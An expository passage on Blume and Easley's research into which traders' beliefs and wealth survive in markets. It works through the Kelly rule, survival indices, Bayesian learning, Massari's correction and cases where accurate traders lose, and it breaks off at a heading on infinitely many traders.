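# Blume and Easley on which traders and beliefs survive in markets

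## The 1992 result: the rule with the fastest-growing wealth share wins

Lawrence Blume and David Easley, economists at Cornell University, have studied for several decades who ends up with the money when people who disagree about the future trade for a very long time. The common expectation is that wealth drifts towards traders who judge the odds better, because those who misjudge them buy the wrong assets at the wrong prices and lose money to the better judges. Rich traders move prices more than poor ones, so prices should also drift towards the better judges' opinion. Blume and Easley call this claim the market selection hypothesis.

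Blume and Easley's 1992 paper, "Evolution and Market Behavior", examined the claim for traders who follow given rules for saving and investing, and found only partial support for it. Such a market can have a clear winner, but the winner is the trader whose share of total wealth grows fastest, and the share of a trader with correct beliefs can grow too slowly to win. In their second paper, from 2006, traders choose how much to save, and the conclusion about attitudes to risk is different.

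The idea that markets select among behaviours began in an argument about firms. Critics of textbook economics had objected that managers lack the information and the tools to maximise profits. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers' reasoning. But he added that selection can only favour the best of the behaviours actually present, as in a race where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection among firms was itself a reason to accept the hypothesis that firms maximise profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, set these passages side by side, and the difference between them matters for what follows.

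Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied the argument to asset markets in the 1960s. In Cootner's version, which was the plainest, forecasters who beat the average accumulate wealth, so their forecasts gain weight and the price moves closer to the true value. People often credit this argument to Friedman, but Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, say this is wrong. None of these writers had a formal model of traders whose purchases set the prices at which they win or lose. Tjalling Koopmans had already complained in 1957 that if economists believe in profit maximisation because of selection, they should model the selection. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, date their own interest to 1981 and say that they coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis" to frame the question of whether markets redirect resources towards rational decision-makers.

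### The Kelly rule

The winning rule in the 1992 model comes from gambling. Blume's lectures *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (2011) give the example of a gambler who, once a day for 50 days, may stake any part of current wealth on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 2/3 and loses it with probability 1/3. Each unit staked returns 4/3 on average, so a gambler who wants the highest expected wealth on the last day stakes everything every day. Expected final wealth is then (4/3)^50, about 1.77 million times the starting sum. But the gambler ends up with nothing unless all 50 bets win, which has a probability of about 1.6 in a billion.

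Suppose the gambler stakes a constant fraction f instead. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Since the gains multiply, their logarithms add, and over many rounds the proportion of wins settles near 2/3. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows per round at close to

2/3 · log(1 + f) + 1/3 · log(1 − f).

This expression peaks at f = 1/3, where it equals 0.0566 (using natural logarithms), or about 5.8% a round with compounding. Fifty rounds at that rate multiply wealth by 17. This is far less than 1.77 million, but it describes a typical gambler rather than one in several hundred million. At f = 2/3, expected wealth still rises by 22% a round, but the logarithm of wealth falls by an average of 0.026 a round, so in the long run wealth shrinks towards zero.

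The rule of maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that no other rule makes wealth grow at a faster exponential rate. The ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly gambler's after n rounds has an expected value of at most 1, so the chance that the rival is ahead by a factor of n² is at most 1/n². These chances add up to a finite sum over all n, which implies that, with probability 1, the rival is that far ahead only finitely many times. After that, any lead the rival has is smaller than a factor of n², which is too small to give it a faster exponential growth rate.

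### From a bet to a market

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds are prices, which depend on how the traders spend their own money. In the 1992 model, traders bet by buying Arrow securities, each of which pays one unit if a named state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists call a market complete when it has one such security for every state, because traders can then bet on anything that might happen.

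In a market with two states, A and B, each trader saves a fraction of their wealth every period, consumes the rest, and divides the savings between securities A and B. If everyone saves the same fraction, the market works like the betting pool at a racecourse. When A occurs, the holders of security A share the entire pool, so a claim to one unit of the pool in that state costs the fraction of the pool staked on A. The price of security A is therefore the average of the traders' investment shares in A, weighted by wealth. For example, if a trader with 80% of the wealth invests 0.6 of their savings in A and a trader with the other 20% invests 0.5, the price is 0.58.

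Next period's wealth follows directly. If A occurs, a trader who saved the fraction δ of wealth w and put the share α of those savings on A now has δαw divided by the price of A. Write this down for two traders, divide one by the other, and the price drops out, because both paid the same price:

new wealth ratio = old wealth ratio × (δ₁α₁) / (δ₂α₂).

If B occurs, 1 − α replaces α. So how one trader's wealth changes relative to another's depends on the two rules and on which states occur. If investment shares are constant, prices have no effect. This cancellation makes the model tractable, and it is special to Arrow securities. With more complicated assets, the best portfolio generally depends on prices.

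It also gives the Kelly rule a simple form. A trader who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth should divide savings in proportion to the probabilities of the states, whatever the prices. In Blume's double-or-nothing bet, for example, staking one third of one's wealth at even odds gives the same payoffs as putting 2/3 on "win" and 1/3 on "lose" when each security costs one half.

To see who wins in the long run, take logarithms of the wealth ratio and average over many periods. By the law of large numbers each state turns up about as often as its true probability. The measure of accuracy that comes out is relative entropy: the sum over states of the true probability times the log of the true probability divided by the share invested. It is zero if the investment shares match the true probabilities and positive otherwise. Blume derives the result for equal savers and then adds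 the adjustment for saving. Per period, the log of trader 1's wealth over trader 2's grows on average by

(log δ₁ − log δ₂) + (relative entropy of trader 2 − relative entropy of trader 1).

If this number is positive, trader 2 vanishes, which in this setting means that their share of total wealth goes to zero.

If the true probability of A is 0.6 and two traders save at the same rate, one putting 0.6 on A and the other 0.5, the first has a relative entropy of zero and the second has 0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. Starting from equal wealth, the first trader takes about 230 periods on average to become 99 times as rich as the second, while the price of A rises from 0.55 to almost 0.60. After 230 periods, the second trader still has about a 6% chance of being richer through luck.

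A higher saving rate can outweigh more accurate beliefs. An advantage of 0.020 a period from accuracy has the same effect as saving about 2% more than one's rival. If the accurate trader saves 93% of wealth each period and the inaccurate one saves 95%, the accurate trader's share of wealth slowly falls toward zero.

The 1992 theorem covers a much wider class of rules, including ones that change with time, history and prices. As Blume and Easley summarise it in their survey, the theorem ranks rules by the expected growth rate of wealth share they produce. If exactly one trader uses a rule that is best by this criterion in all circumstances, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if nobody else were in the market. A trader has a maximal growth rate if they save at least as large a fraction of their wealth as anyone else and always invest in proportion to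 the true probabilities given the history so far. Someone with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience would behave this way, so Friedman's intuition holds for this one type of trader.

### Correct beliefs that lose

It does not hold for rational traders in general. Logarithmic utility is one of many attitudes to risk, and rational choice theory does not require it. Economists measure these attitudes by relative risk aversion, which is how strongly a person avoids risking a given fraction of their wealth. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility and is lower for people who are more comfortable with risk.

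Bottazzi and Dindo (2013), in *Selection in asset markets*, work out what such traders do in a market with two Arrow securities, where each trader looks one period ahead and maximises expected utility. Let b be the trader's probability for state A, p the price of security A, and γ the trader's relative risk aversion. The ratio of the money put on A to the money put on B is then

(b / (1 − b))^(1/γ) × ((1 − p) / p)^((1 − γ)/γ).

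With γ = 1, the second factor disappears and the trader's investment shares equal their beliefs. With γ below 1, the trader invests more in whichever security looks cheap. The table applies the formula to traders who correctly believe that A has probability 0.6. The relative entropy of each investment share is in brackets.

| Price of security A | Share on A, risk aversion 1 | Share on A, risk aversion 0.5 | Share on A, risk aversion 0.25 |
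|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 (0) | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.84 (0.156) |
| 0.55 | 0.60 (0) | 0.65 (0.005) | 0.73 (0.043) |
| 0.60 | 0.60 (0) | 0.60 (0) | 0.60 (0) |

Suppose a rival with logarithmic utility and the same saving rate wrongly believes that the probability of A is 0.55. The rival puts 0.55 on A at any price and has a relative entropy of 0.005. While the price stays near one half, the accurate trader with risk aversion 0.5 falls behind, because their relative entropy is 0.019. The accurate trader has made no mistake in reasoning and gets the gamble they prefer. Before consumption, their expected wealth rises by 7.7% a period and the rival's by only 2%. But the accurate trader's expectation depends heavily on lucky runs, as it did for the gambler who staked everything, and the log of their wealth grows by only 0.1% a period, against 1.5% for the rival.

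Prices need not stay near one half, however. As the mistaken trader gets richer, the price moves towards 0.55, where the two traders are practically level, so in this pair the accurate trader loses ground for a time but survives. A bolder accurate trader, with risk aversion of 0.25, is driven out if the mistaken trader already owns nearly everything, because at a price of 0.55 the accurate trader's relative entropy is 0.043, more than eight times the rival's. If the bold trader instead starts with nearly all the wealth, the price sits near 0.60, that trader invests almost exactly 0.60 in A, and the mistaken trader is likely to vanish. In this second pair, the initial distribution of wealth and early luck decide which trader survives.

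Bottazzi and Dindo simulated a starker case, with two equally likely states. One trader had logarithmic utility and put the probability of the first state at 0.25. The other had risk aversion of 0.5 and put it at 0.65, which is closer to the truth. They started with equal wealth. The trader with the better beliefs took over the market in one simulated run, and the trader with the worse beliefs took over in another, leaving the price at 0.25. With the same beliefs but risk aversion raised to 2 and 1 respectively, neither trader vanished. Each did better when the other was rich, and wealth and prices swung back and forth without settling, so someone who saw only the prices would conclude that the underlying odds kept changing.

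As a trader's risk aversion grows without limit, the formula approaches the rule of investing in each security in proportion to its price, which amounts to holding a slice of the whole market. A trader who does this earns the market return in every state, so with equal saving their wealth share never changes. They survive without needing any opinion about the odds, whereas a trader with correct beliefs can be ruined by betting on them too aggressively.

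Blume and Easley conclude that some rational investment rules fail to maximise growth even when all traders save equally, and that traders who use them can lose everything to people whose rules no rational person would adopt. Similarly, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends will almost surely go bankrupt in finite time. Blume and Easley explain that the best dividend policy caps the earnings the firm retains, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. In both cases the decision-maker pursues a coherent goal other than staying in business.

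### Wealth shares as Bayesian weights

When traders all save at the same rate and bet their beliefs, their wealth shares change exactly as the weights on competing models do under Bayes' rule. A statistician who is unsure which of several models is right gives each a weight. After each observation, the statistician multiplies each model's weight by the probability of what happened under that model, then divides by the weighted average of those probabilities. In the market, each trader's wealth share is multiplied by the share they invested in the state that occurred, then divided by that state's price, which is the average of all traders' investment shares in it, weighted by wealth.

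The two traders in the earlier example bet 0.6 and 0.5 on A with equal wealth, so the price of A is 0.55. If A occurs, the first trader's share rises from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.6 / 0.55, or about 0.545. If B occurs, it falls to about 0.444. A statistician using Bayes' rule who began with equal weights on the hypotheses "0.6" and "0.5" would arrive at the same figures, and would forecast A with a probability equal to the market price. Blume and Easley write, "The market is a Bayesian learner." This is true even if no trader ever changes their beliefs, because the updating happens entirely through gains and losses.

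The equivalence depends on traders saving at the same rate and betting their beliefs. If saving rates differ, wealth also flows towards traders who save more, regardless of the evidence. The investment shares of traders who do not bet their beliefs no longer match what they think.

A Bayesian whose candidate models are all wrong ends up putting all the weight on the least wrong one, if there is just one such model. Similarly, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth, if there is just one such trader. When two traders are equally far from the truth, neither has a systematic advantage, and the log of their wealth ratio wanders without direction. Blume shows that with more than three states, a trader who is tied for best may still vanish. This happens to a trader whose beliefs lie between those of the others who are tied, while those with more extreme beliefs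 each come close to owning the whole market again and again.

This is a mathematical version of Alchian's race, since a market that works through selection alone can be no more accurate in the long run than its best trader. Its price can, however, be more accurate for a time. Suppose the true probability of A is again 0.6, and one trader bets 0.7 on A while the other bets 0.4. When the first trader owns two thirds of the wealth, their errors offset each other and the price is exactly 0.6. But the first trader has a relative entropy of about 0.023, against 0.081 for the second, and so continues to gain wealth share until the price settles at 0.7.

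## The 2006 result: beliefs and patience decide survival in complete markets

In the 1992 setting, the bold trader with correct beliefs lost to a mistaken rival when both saved the same fixed fraction of their wealth. Later models let traders plan their consumption for every future date and course of events, so each saves whatever the plan requires.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that if traders choose their own saving and are equally patient, those who predict accurately end up richest and drive out the rest. His proof concerns economies in which consumption comes from Lucas trees, which are assets with uncertain yields. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that the kind of asset does not matter. Their theorem holds for any Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning any division of consumption in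 which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Every equilibrium of a complete market is Pareto-optimal, so the theorem covers them all, provided that total resources stay within fixed bounds. It also allows some traders to be more patient than others.

### Deriving the survival index

The model has a finite number of traders who live forever. Each has a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which measures how much they value next period's utility relative to this period's. A trader values a plan by multiplying the utility of consumption at each date t by β^t, adding up over all dates, and averaging over possible histories using the probabilities the trader assigns to them.

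Under two assumptions, everyone consumes something after every history. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and each trader gives positive probability to every finite history that can occur. A trader who thought a possible event impossible would sell all their consumption in that event and have nothing to consume if it happened.

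In a complete market, a trader can move consumption between any two histories at the going prices. The best plan therefore satisfies, for every history h of length t,

β^t × p(h) × u′(c(h)) = m × q(h).

Here p(h) is the probability the trader assigns to history h, u′(c(h)) is marginal utility at the planned consumption, q(h) is today's price of one unit of consumption delivered after h, and m is a constant that is lower for richer traders. If the left side were larger than the right, the trader would gain by buying more consumption after h and less after other histories.

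Everyone faces the same q(h). Dividing trader 2's condition by trader 1's removes it:

u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = constant × (β₁/β₂)^t × p₁(h) / p₂(h).

Blume and Easley derive the same equation without prices by maximising a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, as a social planner would. This is why the theorem applies to all Pareto-optimal allocations.

Now suppose that the states are independent draws with fixed probabilities, and that each trader knows this but may have the probabilities wrong. Take the logarithm of the equation and divide by t. The constant then fades away. By the law of large numbers, the term with the two traders' beliefs settles at the difference between their relative entropies. The whole expression converges to

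(log β₁ − relative entropy of trader 1) − (log β₂ − relative entropy of trader 2).

Blume and Easley call the quantity in each bracket the trader's survival index. If trader 1 has the higher index, the ratio of trader 2's marginal utility to trader 1's grows exponentially, so either trader 2's goes to infinity or trader 1's goes to zero. Trader 1's cannot go to zero, because total resources are bounded and trader 1's marginal utility cannot fall below its value when trader 1 consumes the maximum. Trader 2's marginal utility must therefore go to infinity, which happens only if trader 2's consumption goes to zero.

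A trader vanishes in this model if their consumption tends to zero. Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose survival index is below the highest in the market vanishes with probability 1.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The utility functions appear only on the left side of the ratio equation, and the right side contains only patience and beliefs. A trader's utility function determines how much they consume at a given marginal utility, so it affects how fast they vanish but not whether they do.

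Letting traders choose how much to save changes the 1992 result for the bold trader. Suppose again that this trader has a risk aversion of 0.25 and that the rival, who has logarithmic utility and believes 0.55, owns nearly everything. Both now have a discount factor of 0.93. The rival saves 93% of wealth at any prices, as people with logarithmic utility do. The bold trader finds the prices so favourable that they put off consumption to bet more, saving about 98.6%. The extra saving adds log(0.986/0.93), or 0.058 a period, to the growth of their wealth relative to the rival's. Their aggressive portfolio still subtracts 0.038, the gap between the two relative entropies, leaving a net gain of 0.020 a period.

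That gain equals the rival's relative entropy divided by the bold trader's risk aversion, 0.005/0.25, and the pattern is general. An accurate trader with a risk aversion of 4 would bet timidly, save slightly less than the rival, and gain only about 0.001 a period. Either accurate trader eventually takes over the market from the rival. In the 1992 comparison, the equal saving rates kept the bold trader from adjusting saving to offset a risky portfolio.

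Risk aversion can still decide the order in which losers disappear. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, gives an example with two equally likely states and equally patient traders. One trader has logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1) and puts the probability of the first state at 0.6. Another has a risk aversion of 5 and puts it at 0.7. If they are alone in the market, the second trader vanishes because its beliefs are less accurate. If a third trader with correct beliefs joins them, both vanish, the first one faster. Once the third trader has nearly everything, each loser's consumption shrinks at a rate equal to the relative entropy of their beliefs divided by their risk aversion, which is 2.0% a period for the first and 1.7% for the second.

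The derivation requires the bound on total resources at only one step. If trader 1's consumption could grow without bound, their marginal utility could fall to zero, and the shape of the utility function would matter again.

### Patience against accuracy

In the earlier market, state A has a true probability of 0.6. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95. The other believes the probability is 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.98.

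| | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.6, discount factor 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Believes 0.5, discount factor 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |

The trader with correct beliefs vanishes. With logarithmic utility, their wealth falls by about 1.1% a period relative to that of the patient, mistaken trader, who becomes 99 times as rich after about 420 periods if they start with equal wealth. The accurate trader would need a discount factor of at least 0.9605 to survive. If it is 0.95, the patient trader still wins with any believed probability between about 0.476 and 0.6.

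To define a correct price, Blume and Easley assume that total resources are the same in every state. Otherwise a claim to consumption in a state with few resources would cost more than its probability warrants, because everyone would want one. Under this assumption, if all traders agree on the probability of a state, the price of its Arrow security equals that probability, after dividing by the sum of the prices to remove discounting. If traders disagree and one has the highest index, prices converge to that trader's beliefs. In the example, the price of A settles at 0.5, even though a trader who knew the correct probability was in the market from the start.

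So the market selection hypothesis holds in this model among equally patient traders. When patience differs, the market selects for the sum of patience and accuracy of beliefs.

### Traders who learn

The traders so far have never revised their forecasts, but the ratio equation also applies to traders who do, because p(h) can be any probability for the whole history. Blume and Easley point out that any rule for forecasting the next state from past observations corresponds to some such belief. For equally patient traders, survival depends on the product of the probabilities that each trader's successive forecasts gave to the events that happened.

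A Bayesian who considers a finite list of models, and gives the true one a prior weight of 0.1, assigns every history at least a tenth of its true probability. The log of the probability they assign is therefore never more than log 10, or about 2.3, below the log of the true probability, however long the market runs. Such a trader survives even against someone who knew the truth from the start. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) analyse this case in detail in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*.

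Most statistical models have parameters that can take a continuous range of values, and there learning has a price that keeps growing. Suppose that a trader has to estimate d parameters, and that the prior is spread smoothly over a region containing the true values. After t observations, the data locate each parameter to within a distance of roughly 1/√t. The prior weight on a region of that size is proportional to t^(−d/2), and the log of the trader's probability for the observed history falls short of the truth by about

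(d/2) log t,

plus a random term that does not grow.

Two Bayesian traders can therefore both learn the truth, and one can still lose out to the other. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, gives an example in which each period's state, A or B, is drawn independently. One trader assumes independence and estimates a single probability of A. The other allows that probability to depend on the previous state, and so estimates two. Both end up with correct forecasts, but the second trader has used some of the data to learn that the two probabilities are equal. With logarithmic utility, the second trader's wealth relative to the first's falls in proportion to 1/√t, which means it falls to about a tenth between period 100 and period 10,000. For any given share of consumption, the probability that the second trader still has that much tends to zero.

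The 2006 paper's result on learners is that among equally patient Bayesians whose priors include the truth, those with more parameters to estimate vanish. A simpler model helps a trader survive only if it is true. If the chance of A did depend on the previous state, the trader with one parameter would keep making the same error forever and fall behind in proportion to t.

The disadvantage of extra parameters is also tiny compared with the effect of a difference in patience, which grows in proportion to t too. If the trader with two parameters has a discount factor of 0.951 and the other has 0.950, greater patience makes up for slower learning after roughly 4,000 periods, and the trader with the simpler model is the one who vanishes.

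### When several traders share the highest index

A trader whose index is below the highest always vanishes, but a trader who ties for the highest is not guaranteed to survive. How tied traders fare against each other depends on luck, namely how far the number of times each state has occurred differs from its expected value.

With two states, this leads to endless reversals in which trader is richer. Suppose again that A has probability 0.6, and that two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility assign it probabilities of 0.50 and 0.695. These beliefs have almost the same relative entropy. After 100 periods, if the number of times A has occurred is one standard deviation from its mean, one trader is more than 50 times as rich as the other, and the price is within 0.004 of the richer trader's belief. In time the other trader catches up and takes the lead. The price therefore never settles,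 and it equals the correct value of 0.6 only briefly as it moves back and forth between 0.50 and 0.695.

With more states, the accumulated luck becomes a random walk with one fewer dimension than there are states. Blume and Easley use this to explain why a trader who is tied for the highest index can vanish if their beliefs lie between those of the others. Whichever way the walk goes, some other trader has bet more heavily on the states that have come up too often, so the trader in the middle does well only while the walk is near its starting point. A random walk in one or two dimensions keeps returning there, so with up to three states the trader in the middle survives, though the fraction of time in which they have any given share of consumption goes to zero. With four or more states, the walk has at least three dimensions and eventually stops returning, so the trader in the middle vanishes.

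If all the tied traders are equally patient, their beliefs must be equally far from the truth, so none of them can be in the middle. A trader in the middle must be less patient and make up for it with more accurate beliefs. That trader's beliefs may even be exactly right. In such a market, prices may come close to the correct values only a finite number of times.

Two arbitrary survival indices would tie exactly only by coincidence, but ties still matter because near-ties look like ties for a very long time. If the survival indices of the two traders in the two-state example differed by 0.0001, the systematic advantage would take about 16 million periods to outgrow one standard deviation of luck.

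### Massari's correction

The proof of the survival index compares traders two at a time. Blume and Easley tried to do the same for learning traders with different discount factors in Theorem 8 of the 2006 paper, but *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) showed by a counterexample that the theorem is incorrect.

The theorem measures a trader's inaccuracy as the relative entropy of their forecast for the next period, summed over all periods. If one trader's total, adjusted for patience, exceeds another's by an amount that grows without limit, the first trader vanishes, according to the theorem. But survival depends on the probabilities that the traders gave to the actual history, and the totals only approximate these. Massari explains that the difference between the totals can go to infinity while the ratio of the probabilities stays bounded.

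The approximation fails only when the gap between the traders' log probabilities grows more slowly than t. The survival index concerns gaps that grow in proportion to t, so the correction does not change it. The result on the number of parameters does involve a slowly growing gap, but it is a separate theorem that uses the probabilities of histories directly. Massari relies on this theorem in his 2019 paper.

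One of Massari's later examples shows how relying on the totals leads to a wrong conclusion. A fair coin decides the state each period. Trader 1 always gives heads a probability of 1/3, and trader 2 always gives it 2/3. A third trader copies whichever of the two has the better record so far and uses 1/2 when they are tied. All three have logarithmic utility and are equally patient. The copier's forecast is never worse than the others' and is exactly right at every tie, so by the reasoning of Theorem 8 the copier should take over the market.

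The copier vanishes. At each tie the copier bets half on each side, while one of the other traders has bet two thirds on the side that comes up, so the copier loses a quarter of their wealth relative to the new leader. The copier then makes the same bets as the leader, so they never recover the loss, and they lose another quarter at the next tie. A fair coin produces about 8 ties in 100 tosses on average, counting the start, and 8 such losses leave the copier with a tenth of their original wealth relative to the leader. Although the copier loses to whichever trader is leading, neither trader 1 nor trader 2 beats the copier in a pairwise comparison, because each repeatedly falls far behind the copier.

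Massari's remedy is to compare each trader with the whole market. Under the same assumptions as before, a trader vanishes if and only if

β^t × p(h) / (the sum of β^t × p(h) over all traders)

tends to zero with probability 1. The proof starts from the condition for the best plan, which ties each trader's marginal utility to their discounted probability for the history divided by the price q(h). Because total resources are bounded above and below, and the number of traders is finite, someone always consumes a substantial amount and nobody consumes an unlimited one. This keeps q(h) within a constant factor of the sum in the denominator, so the sum can stand in for the price.

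If all traders are equally patient, the denominator is proportional to the probability that a Bayesian who started with equal weights on all the traders' beliefs would have given to the history. A trader survives only if the probability their own beliefs gave to the history does not shrink to zero relative to the Bayesian's. Prices in a complete market therefore behave like a Bayesian's forecasts, up to a constant factor, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk. In the 1992 setting, prices matched a Bayesian's forecasts exactly, but only when traders bet their beliefs.

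The condition also determines whether a trader who takes the market's prices as probabilities survives. Massari considers the case where all traders are equally patient and have the same constant risk aversion, total resources are constant, and the lead keeps changing among the other traders, who disagree. With logarithmic utility, the price-follower's share never changes. With risk aversion above 1, the price-follower ends up with everything, and with risk aversion below 1, the price-follower vanishes. This happens because the other traders all think prices are wrong, which leads them to save less when risk aversion is above 1 and more when it is below 1. The price-follower thinks prices are right and doesn't adjust their saving in this way. The result is consistent with the theorem that only beliefs and patience matter, because everyone's risk aversion affects prices, and this trader uses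 prices as beliefs.

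## Where accurate traders lose: exceptions found from 2006 onwards

The 2006 theorem assumes a complete market, total resources that stay within fixed bounds, and a finite number of traders who maximise discounted expected utility. Other work drops these assumptions one at a time. In most of the resulting markets, a trader with correct beliefs can lose to someone who is mistaken and no more patient.

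### Incomplete markets

In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two traders live off their initial wealth and can hold only one asset, which they buy from a third trader. Each unit of money invested returns 2 units a period later. One of the two knows this, and the other is certain every period that the return will be 3. Both have a discount factor of 1/√8, or about 0.35, and a relative risk aversion of 1/2.

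A trader with discount factor β and risk aversion γ who expects a certain return R does best to save the fraction

β^(1/γ) × R^((1 − γ)/γ)

of their wealth each period. With these numbers the fraction is R/8, so the accurate trader saves 1/4 and the optimist saves 3/8. The asset really returns 2 to both of them, so the accurate trader's wealth halves each period while the optimist's falls by only a quarter. The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's therefore grows by a factor of 3/2 each period. If they start out equal, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from one half to under 2% in ten periods.

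The return is always lower than the optimist expects, but nobody can profit from the mistake. In a complete market, the accurate trader could sell the optimist a security that pays only if the return is 3, and would never have to pay out. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows how a missing market can protect a mistaken trader. The outcome also requires risk aversion below 1. Above 1, people who expect a higher return save less, so a trader who underestimated the return would grow richer relative to the accurate one.

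Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that the problem is general. They prove that for any trader who survives in an incomplete market, some beliefs that never converge to the truth would have allowed the same survival. A trader's best plan satisfies one equation per asset, which sets the asset's price equal to its payoffs weighted by the trader's probabilities and marginal utilities. In a complete market there are as many equations as states, so only one set of probabilities fits a trader's behaviour, but with fewer assets than states, many sets fit. Traders who differed only in which of these sets they held would buy the same things at the same prices, so none would have an advantage over the others.

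A trader who makes such errors acts like someone with better beliefs. But Coury and Sciubba also construct markets in which the survivor's errors affect prices. One trader has correct beliefs, and the other is less patient and mistaken in a way that leaves neither wanting to trade. For instance, an impatient person who would normally borrow may hold back because they wrongly expect hard times. The two traders then live on their own incomes forever, and both survive. If the mistaken trader learned the truth, asset prices would change, and that trader might no longer survive.

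### Growing economies

The survival index relies on total resources being bounded. Suppose instead that they grow at a rate g, so that they are proportional to e^(gt), and that each trader has a constant relative risk aversion γ. Marginal utility is then consumption to the power −γ, and the equation comparing two traders becomes

c₁^γ₁ / c₂^γ₂ = constant × (β₁/β₂)^t × p₁(h) / p₂(h).

Now write each trader's consumption as a share x of total resources. The left side becomes x₁^γ₁ / x₂^γ₂ multiplied by e^((γ₁ − γ₂)gt). Move the growth factor to the right, take logarithms and divide by t, and the log of x₁^γ₁ / x₂^γ₂ grows per period at

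(survival index of trader 1 − γ₁g) − (survival index of trader 2 − γ₂g).

Growth therefore lowers each trader's index by their relative risk aversion times the growth rate. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, likewise finds that survival depends on accuracy, patience and risk aversion together.

Suppose state A has a true probability of 0.6, resources grow by 2% a period in either state, and two traders are equally patient. The accurate trader has a risk aversion of 3, which at this growth rate lowers their index by 0.060. The other trader has logarithmic utility and believes the probability is 0.5. The wrong belief lowers this trader's index by 0.020 and growth lowers it by another 0.020. The total of 0.040 is smaller than the accurate trader's 0.060, so the trader with the wrong belief takes over the market. If the two start with equal consumption, the accurate trader's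 share falls to 1% after about 625 periods. If growth were below about 1% a period, the accurate trader would win.

The accurate trader loses because people with high risk aversion also dislike uneven consumption over time. In a growing economy, they spend some of their future wealth early, while people with low risk aversion are more willing to wait. Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen without uncertainty, so the term "risk aversion" is misleading here. In a shrinking economy, higher risk aversion is an advantage.

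Losing is also milder here than in the 2006 model. The accurate trader's share of the total shrinks toward zero, but their consumption keeps growing by about 1.3% a period.

If all traders have the same preferences, the growth terms cancel and, in Yan's model, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive in the limit. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, find that such traders can survive if nobody consumes until a distant final date. Much as in the 1992 model, traders then cannot make up for a slow-growing portfolio by saving more. A trader with correct beliefs and a risk aversion above 1 invests too cautiously for the fastest growth, and moderate optimism corrects this. If both traders have a risk aversion of 3 and the volatility of dividends is 15% a year, an optimist who overestimates annual growth by up to 9 percentage points drives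 out the accurate trader. Pessimists and more extreme optimists lose to the accurate trader.

Prices can stay wrong for a long time even when the accurate trader ends up with almost all the wealth. Kogan and colleagues made this the main point of the version they published in 2006. In one numerical example in the draft, both traders have logarithmic utility, a stock pays a single dividend after 400 years, and one trader underestimates its annual growth by 4.5 percentage points. By year 150, this pessimist typically has about 0.1% of the wealth, but by their formula the stock's price is about 1% of what it would be if the accurate trader were alone.

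This happens because the price is a wealth-weighted harmonic mean of the two traders' valuations, and a very low value pulls such a mean down sharply. With 250 years to go, the pessimist values the stock at about 1/77,000 of the accurate trader's valuation. The example depends on a persistent error and an extremely distant payoff, but it shows that a trader's influence on prices can far exceed their share of wealth.

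### Recursive preferences and ambiguity aversion

In the standard model, relative risk aversion measures both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to move consumption between dates. Many economists now use recursive preferences, which separate the two. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, finds that less accurate traders can take over, or coexist with accurate ones, for a broad range of plausible values where risk aversion exceeds reluctance to move consumption between dates.

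QuantEcon's open online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* calculates the boundaries for an optimist who overestimates annual growth by half a percentage point. The volatility of growth is 2% a year. Both traders have the same preferences, and their reluctance to move consumption between dates is set at 0.67.

| Relative risk aversion | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
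| Below 0.39 | Either trader may take over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader takes over |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

The optimist holds more of the risky asset and earns a premium for doing so. They also save more because they expect high returns. But the volatility of their large position slows the growth of their wealth. In the standard model, the net effect depends only on the accuracy of beliefs, but with recursive preferences it can depend on other things too. Higher risk aversion helps the optimist by raising the premium and making their position less extreme.

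In 2008, Scott Condie studied traders who are averse to ambiguity. Such a trader considers a set of probabilities and chooses the portfolio with the best worst case. Suppose state A has probability 0.6 and the trader considers anything from 0.5 to 0.7 possible. At a price of 0.6, they judge buying A as if its probability were 0.5 and selling it as if its probability were 0.7, so they do neither.

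Blume and Easley report Condie's finding that ambiguity-averse traders can survive alongside an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs if total resources are the same in every state. If total resources vary, someone has to bear the risk. An ambiguity-averse trader who refuses it forgoes the return for bearing it, and one who accepts it acts as if the worst case were true. Both vanish, even though the truth lies well inside the range they consider. Whether ambiguity-averse traders survive or vanish, they have no long-run effect on prices, so ambiguity aversion cannot explain lasting mispricing in a complete market that also contains an accurate expected-utility trader.

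### Infinitely many traders

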